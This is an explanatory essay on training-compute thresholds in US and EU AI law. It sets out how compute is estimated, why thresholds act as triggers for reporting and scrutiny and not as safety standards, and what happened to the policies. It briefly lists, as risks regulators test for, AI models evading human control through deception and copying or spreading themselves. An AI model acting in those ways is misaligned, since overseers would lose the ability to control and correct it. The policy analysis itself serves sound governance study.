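# Training-compute thresholds in AI law: triggers for scrutiny, not safety standards

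## What training compute measures, and what a safety standard would say

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that attaches obligations to an AI model once the computation used to train it passes a stated amount. The first came in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, calls the order the "first living example" of such a rule. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. The EU AI Act of June 2024 sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that any such model above the threshold carries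 systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, and gives the developers of those models extra duties.

A company that exceeds either figure must report to a government or examine its model more closely. Somebody must then decide on other grounds whether the model is acceptable, because neither figure marks the point at which a model stops being safe.

The EU applies the same sort of rule to cash. Anyone carrying €10,000 or more across its borders must declare it to customs. The amount doesn't prove where the money came from, since the rule covers an honest traveller with €12,000 and misses a drug dealer with €9,000. The threshold is a trigger that determines who must report or be examined, not whether anything is wrong.

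By contrast, a new car must pass safety tests to satisfy government regulations and public expectations (Conn, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence*, Future of Life Institute website). A crash test has a published limit, for instance on the force that reaches a dummy's chest, and a car that exceeds the limit fails. A safety standard is a rule with a test of this kind, and a product that passes the test counts as acceptably safe.

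Triggers are common in other fields of law. Heim and Koessler (2024) give two examples in *Training Compute Thresholds*. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level, and carries out a thorough study only if it has. The 45 million threshold determines which platforms must assess their risks, not whether a platform is safe.

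### The standard that governments did not have

Before 2023, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, doubted that governments had any equivalent of the crash test to enforce. Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, came closest to saying so. According to the Cato Institute's review of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he held that nobody could yet give governments implementable recommendations for keeping control of AI systems, because the terms "safe and controllable" had no precise meaning (the wording is the reviewer's). Russell expected this to change, and thought that once the terms were defined, it might become feasible to specify how software must be designed to count as safe and controllable.

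Andrew Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020) that a law or professional standard usually passes only if its demands look technologically achievable. He wrote that "some amount of traction on a technical area" often has to come before a government can realistically insist that companies adopt solutions and improve them. A large company can easily call a rule unreasonable if the technique it requires is ten years of research away, but that objection is weaker if the technique is only one year away. Critch wanted computer scientists to anticipate the governance demands of the next 10 to 30 years and have working solutions ready, without exaggerating how complete those solutions were.

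Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was much bleaker in an early September 2021 chat, published on MIRI's website as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) An anonymous participant asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He answered "Technical difficulties" and added that everybody would still die "even if the social situation were vastly improved", because a handful of coordinated projects, or even of major governments, could not stop somebody else from building AGI a few months or years later. People sometimes confuse this with Russell's complaint, but the two need different remedies, since a good safety standard that answered Russell would do little about a rival who ignored the standard.

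Critch also calculates how demanding a standard might have to be. Suppose that people carry out some operation with AI systems a million times, and that a single failure would be a catastrophe. To be even 55% sure that all million are safe, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. Legislators could easily write such a pass mark into a statute, but it would be very hard to verify that a system met it. In a reply beneath Critch's essay, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described part of the difficulty. The tester can examine a property only at training time, but wants to know whether the system will keep it consistently afterwards. In the same discussion, Daniel Filan worried that a demand companies are able to meet can still be a bad one, and he pointed to industries that capture their regulators, so that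 the rules are lenient on incumbents and strict on newcomers.

### Counting operations

Regulators in 2023 had no equivalent of a crash test for AI models, but they could count the arithmetic operations used to train one. Training a model means repeatedly exposing it to data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication.

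Training compute is a total number of operations, and it is easily confused with the speed of the hardware, which is measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 such chips running nonstop for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks.

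Developers have two ways to estimate the total, and one of them needs only the design of the model. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token of training data it makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter so that the prediction improves. The forward pass costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass costs about twice that. The sum is six, and so Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the research centre of the European Commission, arrive at a formula that also appears in the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) for providers of general-purpose models:

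C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, and Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

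The result is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the executive order's 10^26. The formula leaves out some work, chiefly the computation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Meta did about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. When Erben and colleagues allow for such details, they get 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%, which still puts the model above the EU threshold and below the executive order's.

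Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, so a smaller model can use more compute than a larger one. The Commission's guidelines include two unnamed models that show this. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while another with only 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

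The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration of training in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or the result of an earlier step, and utilisation is usually between 20% and 60% when training language models, according to Erben and colleagues. For one model with a billion parameters, the Commission multiplies 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips by a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 50%, and gets about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

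Each method can check the other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At the Commission's figure for peak speed, those chips would need 68 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, 45 days at 60% and about 136 days at 20%. Erben and colleagues say that large training runs usually last two to four months, so the estimate from the design is at least plausible.

In a comparison of 23 models by the research organisation Epoch AI, cited by Erben and colleagues, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. That difference would not matter for Llama 3.1, but it could determine which side of a threshold a model falls on, since a developer might get 0.8 × 10^25 by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other. The Commission lets providers choose their method, provided that the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues would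 prefer providers to report both figures, so that a large gap prompts a closer look.

It is harder to decide which operations to count. Most of the compute goes into pre-training, the first large run, in which the model learns from a mass of general data. Developers then refine the model through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They wrote in 2024 that post-training usually added around 1% to the compute, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of (apart from one small robotics model), and that developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be very burdensome. But they also cite estimates that post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The AI Act's recitals include post-training, defining the cumulative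 amount of compute as the computation used in all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment.

A year later, Erben and colleagues reported a share of about 20% for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They also describe a much smaller example from Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI refined from an existing 405-billion-parameter model. The step that taught the model to prefer the better of two answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute in the original training, and raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call the overall gain marginal, but add that steps that use so little compute can greatly strengthen particular abilities, including ones that matter for systemic risk. Counting every operation in such a step would still barely change the total compute.

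Training compute is relatively easy to measure, but the Commission has still had to decide what to include, and some of its choices are debatable. If a developer generates 100 artificial examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for generating all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. The total excludes compute for testing the model, for experiments that only informed the engineers, and for training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a technique known as distillation.

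### From compute to risk

The case for counting operations depends on scaling laws, which are experimentally observed relationships between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of the errors in its predictions. They are usually power laws, in which every tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same proportion of the error that can still be removed, as long as the developer enlarges the model and its training data together. The curve is smooth enough for developers to forecast a large model's loss from the losses of small ones, but the model's abilities are much harder to forecast. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that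 accepts only exactly right answers hides gradual improvement. They may well be right, but a regulator worried about a particular ability will often care about exactly right answers, so the jumps still make it difficult to judge danger from a count of operations.

Heim and Koessler explain that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, and the last depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. DeepSeek's models have since cast doubt on the proxy by combining high capability with training compute below the EU threshold.

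Heim and Koessler give six reasons for recommending training compute. The first, and the only one that concerns safety, is that compute tracks risk through the chain of correlations. They call this feature "the most important but also perhaps the most controversial".

The other five concern running a regulation. Compute is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it at little cost from the model's specifications or hardware records, and the result is a single number. Training data quality has no such number, and capability benchmarks soon go out of date. Developers can also estimate compute before training, because a run that occupies tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars needs a budget. They can therefore have protections against theft in place while the model is still in training. Outsiders can verify the figure too. Firms that rent out computing power can see how much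 a customer uses without seeing the model's design or data, whereas a capability test may require access to sensitive details.

Training compute also indicates cost. Heim and Koessler roughly estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for chips and leaving out salaries and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore spares start-ups and university laboratories, though less so each year, because the number of operations a dollar buys doubles about every two years.

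The remaining feature is that compute is hard to reduce without losing capability. A company could make its model do worse on a particular benchmark to avoid a law and lose almost nothing of value, but if it cuts compute while keeping the same design and training method, it gets a weaker model. This makes a compute threshold hard to evade, which would be useful in any rule, including a tax. It bears on safety only through the correlation between compute and risk, which is the reason to presume that a less capable model trained below the threshold is also less dangerous. Better algorithms make the threshold easier to avoid because they deliver the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler class that as natural progress rather than evasion, which is a fair description of developers' motives but doesn't help the regulator much.

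Erben and colleagues give four of the same reasons. That is weaker confirmation than it might seem, since Heim is one of the colleagues.

Engine size would do quite well on this list. The manufacturer knows it before building the car, an inspector can check it, it rises with the car's price, and nobody can shrink an engine without giving up some power. It is also loosely related to danger. A government could sensibly use engine size to decide which cars to examine first, but not to decide which cars protect their passengers. Heim and Koessler describe a similar role for compute when they call it an initial filter.

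To tell a trigger from a standard in an actual law, it helps to ask the same five questions each time:

- What brings a model or its developer under the rule?
- What duty follows?
- Who judges the result?
- Against what test?
- What happens if the model fails?

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new car in Europe has to submit it for testing. An approval authority compares the results with published limits, and a car that exceeds them cannot go on sale. A traveller carrying €12,000 in cash has to declare it because of the amount, and a customs officer reads the form. The traveller can be penalised for hiding the money or for a separate crime behind it, but no limit applies to the amount itself.

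## The 2023 US executive order: reports above 10^26 operations

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Much of the order, which fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, concerns matters such as privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. The compute threshold is in section 4.2, which gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers.

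Biden needed an existing legal power to demand those reports, and he used the information-gathering power in the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to keep American industry able to supply the country's defence. The Act allows the president to require reports, inspect a company's books and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of what US industry could contribute to national defence.

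### A definition in words and a test in numbers

The reports concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict one part of the data from another, without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in a wide range of contexts. Such a model must also perform highly, or be easy to modify so that it performs highly, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gives three examples:

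- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in many kinds of target
- evading human control through deception

Safeguards don't take a model out of the definition. A model that could explain how to make a nerve agent counts even if its developer has trained it to refuse.

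A company can only find out whether a model fits this description by testing it, and the government wanted to hear about models before anyone had built them. The order therefore applied to "potential" dual-use foundation models. It left the Secretary of Commerce to choose the technical conditions that would identify them, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update those conditions regularly. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report:

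- any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins, whose training took more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

The order counts both integer operations, which use whole numbers, and floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler prefer this to the EU's wording, which mentions only floating-point operations, because developers might one day train models with a different kind of arithmetic.

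The condition for clusters is a speed of 10^20 operations per second, while the threshold for models is a total of 10^26 operations. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press report from 2024, confuses the two and gives the threshold for models as 10^26 operations per second. About 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, would meet the condition for clusters. Meta used 16,384 of them, about a sixth of that number, for Llama 3.1 405B. A cluster that just met the condition could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% utilisation, so the condition let the government identify who could train a reportable model quickly.

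The compute thresholds and the definition cover different sets of models. A large general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that could break into many kinds of industrial software unaided would meet the definition but fall below the interim threshold. A company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have had to report it even if the model performed poorly at every dangerous task. A biological model with five billion parameters has too few to meet the definition, but its developer would have had to report it if the training took more than 10^23 operations.

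The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and the argument for it is weaker. Before setting a threshold for any special field, Heim and Koessler would ask whether more compute reliably produces more capable and riskier models there, and how many developers the threshold would cover. They are unsure about biology on both counts. Scaling laws are not well established for specialised tools such as protein-structure predictors, and data quality matters much more to what these tools can do. The tools also need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover many developers. Heim and Koessler think a threshold could make more sense for language models trained on biological data, though the evidence on scaling is limited there too. According to an estimate they cite, one model had passed 10^23 by July 2024.

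### What a company had to report

A company above the threshold had to describe its current and planned training activities and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, the parameters that training produces, and how it secured them physically and digitally. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so this part of the report was useful whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous.

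Finally, companies had to report the results of red-teaming, which the order defines as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, usually by adopting an adversary's methods. They also had to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives, such as changes to improve the model's performance on these tests. Companies were to base the testing on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

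Companies were to start reporting in late January 2024, but NIST had until late July, 270 days after the order, to write the guidance. In the meantime, the order told companies to include the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model might copy or spread itself. Heim and Koessler point out that the order didn't require red-teaming or security measures, but they expected the reporting duty to push companies strongly towards both, since no company wants to look irresponsible to its regulator.

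No test result could have barred a model under section 4.2. The section sets no limit on a model's dangerous abilities, and it gives no official the task of approving a model or the power to stop its release. The word "prohibit" occurs once, to enforce a reporting requirement for American cloud companies. Commerce was to propose rules requiring those companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model with potential for cyberattacks. The interim test was again 10^26 operations, combined here with the condition for clusters. The companies would also have to prohibit foreign firms from reselling their services unless the resellers submitted similar reports.

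In December 2024, Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, called the order a "light touch" and said that the government had "very little control over what companies put out in the United States". He was speaking at an event whose transcript the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published as *International AI Policy* (2024).

The instructions to NIST come closer to a safety standard. Section 4.1 told the agency to write guidelines and best practices "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". NIST was to start an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing dangerous capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, set out procedures for red-teaming, and help provide testbeds where developers could try out their systems. The Department of Energy was to build tools for checking whether a model's outputs could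 help with nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. These instructions concerned how to test, and section 4.1 did not ask either body to say which results would be unacceptable. A company could therefore have followed the guidance in full, found that its model was good at designing pathogens, and met its duty under section 4.2 by reporting that result and any measures it had taken.

### Where 10^26 came from

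*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that various scholars and AI laboratories had supported a compute threshold before the October 2023 order. But neither section 4.2 of the order nor the rule that the Commerce Department later proposed to carry it out gives a reason for choosing 10^26 over, say, 3 × 10^25. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Associated Press that the metric had emerged in "good faith" before the order, but that doesn't explain the choice of number either.

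Heim and Koessler write that the thresholds were designed to capture future models, and that nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024. They put the most advanced models of the time between 10^25 and 10^26. In September 2024 the Commerce Department wrote that the figure exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, which is tenfold in about 20 months. Whoever chose 10^26 could therefore expect it to exempt the models already on the market and cover the next generation or the one after.

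One reasonable argument for the 10^26 threshold is that a model larger than any before it may have abilities nobody has seen, so an early report is most useful for that model. Scott Wiener, a California state senator who put the same figure into a bill, argued that it spared models that people had already tested and found unable to cause critical harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a high threshold may miss risky models. The EU chose a lower threshold, which also covers models already in use.

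Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's nonprofit research division, found "no clear scientific support" for using such figures as a proxy for risk, according to the Associated Press. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who supports thresholds, said only that the number was "sort of the best thing we have". Their positions overlap, since Aguirre agreed that the thresholds don't capture exactly what regulators want. Both Wiener and the Biden order treated the figure as temporary.

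### The rule that Commerce proposed

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. In September, the bureau proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

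Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau every quarter if it was carrying out, or planned to carry out within six months, "any AI model training run using more than 10^26 computational operations". A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions on the same subjects as in the order, and the company would have 30 days to reply. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete reply and seven days to answer a request for clarification. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

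This trigger does not mention risk. The proposal later repeats the long definition of a dual-use foundation model to help describe what the bureau would ask about, but who must report depends only on the compute threshold. The bureau left the biological models to a separate survey. It also proposed a different test for clusters, raising the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one place.

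The proposed rule ties the reporting duty to a training run, and it defines training broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It doesn't specify whether a developer must add later fine-tuning to the original run's total. For a model trained with 0.95 × 10^26 operations, that could determine whether the developer has to report it.

The bureau's stated reasons were mostly about defence. It wanted to know how many companies could build such models, whether makers of weapons and security software could rely on them, and how well developers protected them from theft and sabotage. It wanted the red-team results partly to judge whether foreign adversaries or terrorists could misuse the models. It also wanted to learn whether the government should act to "stimulate development" of dual-use models, so an official could treat the same report as a warning or as a reason to invest.

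The law firm Hinckley Allen warned clients in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that companies would risk civil and criminal penalties if they failed to comply. The proposal set deadlines for correcting inadequate paperwork, but it set no consequence for a bad test result that a company reported fully and on time.

### An early look at the developers, or results without a test

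The order looks sensible as a way for the government to learn what the largest developers were doing. Buchanan explained that the Department of Defense had paid for much of the early work on nuclear technology, space flight and the internet, so officials understood those technologies and could shape them. Because private companies paid for the most advanced AI, the government no longer gained that knowledge automatically.

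Eight months after the mandatory survey, the bureau estimated in the Commerce proposal that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It may have kept the range wide to protect confidential answers. If the range reflected what it knew, the government could not tell whether any company exceeded the thresholds. Finding out would take companies little time, since the bureau put the total burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of two or three people.

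In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, predicted that anyone who crossed the 10^26 threshold would spend "a lot of time dealing with government agencies". Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, asked on a podcast what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model of that size. Section 4.2 would have required the developer to report to the Commerce Department, but would not have stopped it from building the model. His objection is stronger against laws that attach stricter duties to the same threshold.

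The demand for red-team results is harder to defend. Suppose one company gives 40 biologists three months with its model and reports that they found some worrying abilities, while another has two engineers ask its model a list of questions for an afternoon and reports that they found none. Both have met the requirement, but an official comparing the reports would probably worry about the more careful company. NIST's guidance was supposed to make such results comparable, but the order required the results before the guidance existed. The official could not have learned how much ability was too much even from comparable results.

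Officials and NIST could still have used several companies' early results to learn more about which tests worked. In Critch's terms, the government was trying to gain some traction before insisting on a solution. On that view, the lack of a test fairly reflected the state of the science in 2023, and the order's main weakness was that it depended on a second step that no law required a later president to take.

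### After the revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. The revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to a note to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* in the U.S. Code. Comments on the Commerce proposal had closed the previous October, and Hinckley Allen had expected a final rule within months. The revocation removed the order that the rule was meant to carry out, but it left the Defense Production Act in place, so a president could order similar reports again.

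In its last week, the Biden administration also issued an export rule that restricted sending the weights of certain advanced models abroad. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the restriction applied above a compute threshold, the same kind of proxy as in the 2023 order. The threshold helped determine what a company could do with its model, but the rule controlled who could receive the weights, not whether the model was safe. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it. State laws still use the 10^26 figure.

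Federal policy returned to the subject on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directed federal agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process by 1 August and use the results to decide whether a model's cyber capabilities made it a "covered frontier model". The order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine such a model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not require developers to obtain a license.

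The 2023 order made reports compulsory above a crude threshold of operations. The new order instead relies on a test for a dangerous ability and makes cooperation voluntary. Such a test is a better guide to danger than a count of operations, at least for cyberattacks, but nobody can run it until a model exists, and outsiders can't check the benchmark because it is classified. The Congressional Research Service says the order may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

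NIST had earlier made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or let the public see the testing. It also mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That measure is much stronger than anything in section 4.2 of the Biden order, and it shows that the government could act against a particular model without a published standard for it to meet.

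On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Each company agreed to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and to keep them from hacking into other systems. Each also agreed to have an internal team check that these controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and a board committee oversee the arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court.

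The accord's external auditor is a real addition to the Biden order, under which companies reported on their own tests. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a single method of testing. Auditors can therefore confirm that each company's controls work as that company intended, even if companies intend quite different things. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, which might later become law. The firms that the standards would bind would thus be drafting them, and Filan's worry about industries capturing their regulators applies with some force when there is no regulator yet.

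One of Trump's orders of 29 September tells agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the force is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI.

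## The EU AI Act: presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act goes further than Biden's order, which made companies report on their models. A provider, the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, must test a model above 10^25 FLOP for systemic risks and reduce any it finds. These heavier duties are meant for models with high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Legally, the amount of compute is only evidence that a model has such capabilities.

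The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the leading models and sets no fixed level of ability or danger. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of *Article 51*, depends on the same comparison because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Such a risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could cause wide-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society at large. A model well behind the leaders therefore falls outside the main definition, even if it could do a lot of damage.

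### Two ways into the category

Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk category by having high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Because this is only a presumption, a model that matches the most capable models with less compute also belongs in the category, and its provider has the same duty to report it.

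The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must then consider a list of criteria. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the list, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. Later criteria include benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it. The annex doesn't weight the criteria, and none of them covers how well the provider has protected the model against misuse.

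A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will meet it (European Commission, *Article 52*). The deadline is early because developers allocate compute in advance, according to the Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer usually knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will exceed the threshold. They want the developer to notify the Commission when it commits the compute, again after training, and once more when the model is final. The first notice would describe the chips, the length of the run, the expected utilisation and the basic design. Officials could use these details to check the compute estimate, but the details would reveal little about the risks of an untrained model.

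If a provider does not report a model, the Commission can designate it as posing systemic risk after finding out about it. The Commission must also publish a list of all such models and keep the list up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

Under Article 55, a provider must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. According to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the provider must do this before it first puts the model on the market, and can use its own staff or outside testers. Article 55 also requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

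Unlike section 4.2 of Biden's order, Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. But it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or a test result that would keep a model off the market. Providers can rely on a separate code of practice to show compliance. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines.

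### What a successful rebuttal proves

Under Article 52(2), a provider above the threshold can contest the classification by arguing, along with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the provider fails to substantiate this argument, the Commission must reject it and the model stays in the category.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines require a provider contesting the presumption of systemic risk to base its case on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. This suggests that the provider is not being held to a safety standard, which would require it to show an official that its model was safe.

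Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^25 FLOP training a model on poor data, and the model is far weaker than the leaders on every benchmark. The company has a good case against the presumption of systemic risk, because its model lacks high-impact capabilities. But it has shown only that other models are more capable. If all the leading models could help an amateur make a nerve agent, a model some way behind them might too.

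A company whose model is as capable as any in the world has a much weaker case against the presumption, even if its safeguards are excellent, because safeguards against misuse don't make the underlying model less capable. The definition in Biden's order worked the same way. This is sensible for a trigger, because a regulator would want to examine the safeguards on such a model before trusting them.

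Because Article 52(2) refers to systemic risks, not capabilities, a provider might still argue that a very capable model is harmless for some other reason, such as that it will run only inside one company's laboratory. A rebuttal on those grounds would come closer to a finding of safety, but the Commission would have no published limit to apply and would have to decide for itself how much risk was acceptable.

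The timing also makes rebuttal harder, because the provider submits its rebuttal with the notification, which may be due before training has begun. To argue from the model's capabilities at that point, the provider has to forecast them from smaller models, and capabilities are much harder to forecast than loss.

A model can also stop meeting the legal criterion over time while its training compute stays above the threshold. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold, was close to the most advanced models in 2024. It can still do everything it could do then, but newer models are now well ahead of it.

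A provider whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. Article 52 does not expressly give this option to a provider whose model entered the category through the compute presumption.

### A number from 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the national governments negotiated one in 2023, over the objections of France, Germany and Italy, which favoured self-regulation through codes of conduct. The deal they reached that December put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable, so the negotiators needed a way to tell the two groups apart. An earlier draft, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52a*, already contained the presumption at 10^25, in nearly the same wording as today's Article 51.

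The Act doesn't explain why the negotiators chose 10^25. Erben and colleagues think they probably wanted to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. Compute estimates for leading models of 2023 support this inference. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 A100 chips. If the chips ran for three months at 40% utilisation, they performed about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that training Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took 5 × 10^25.

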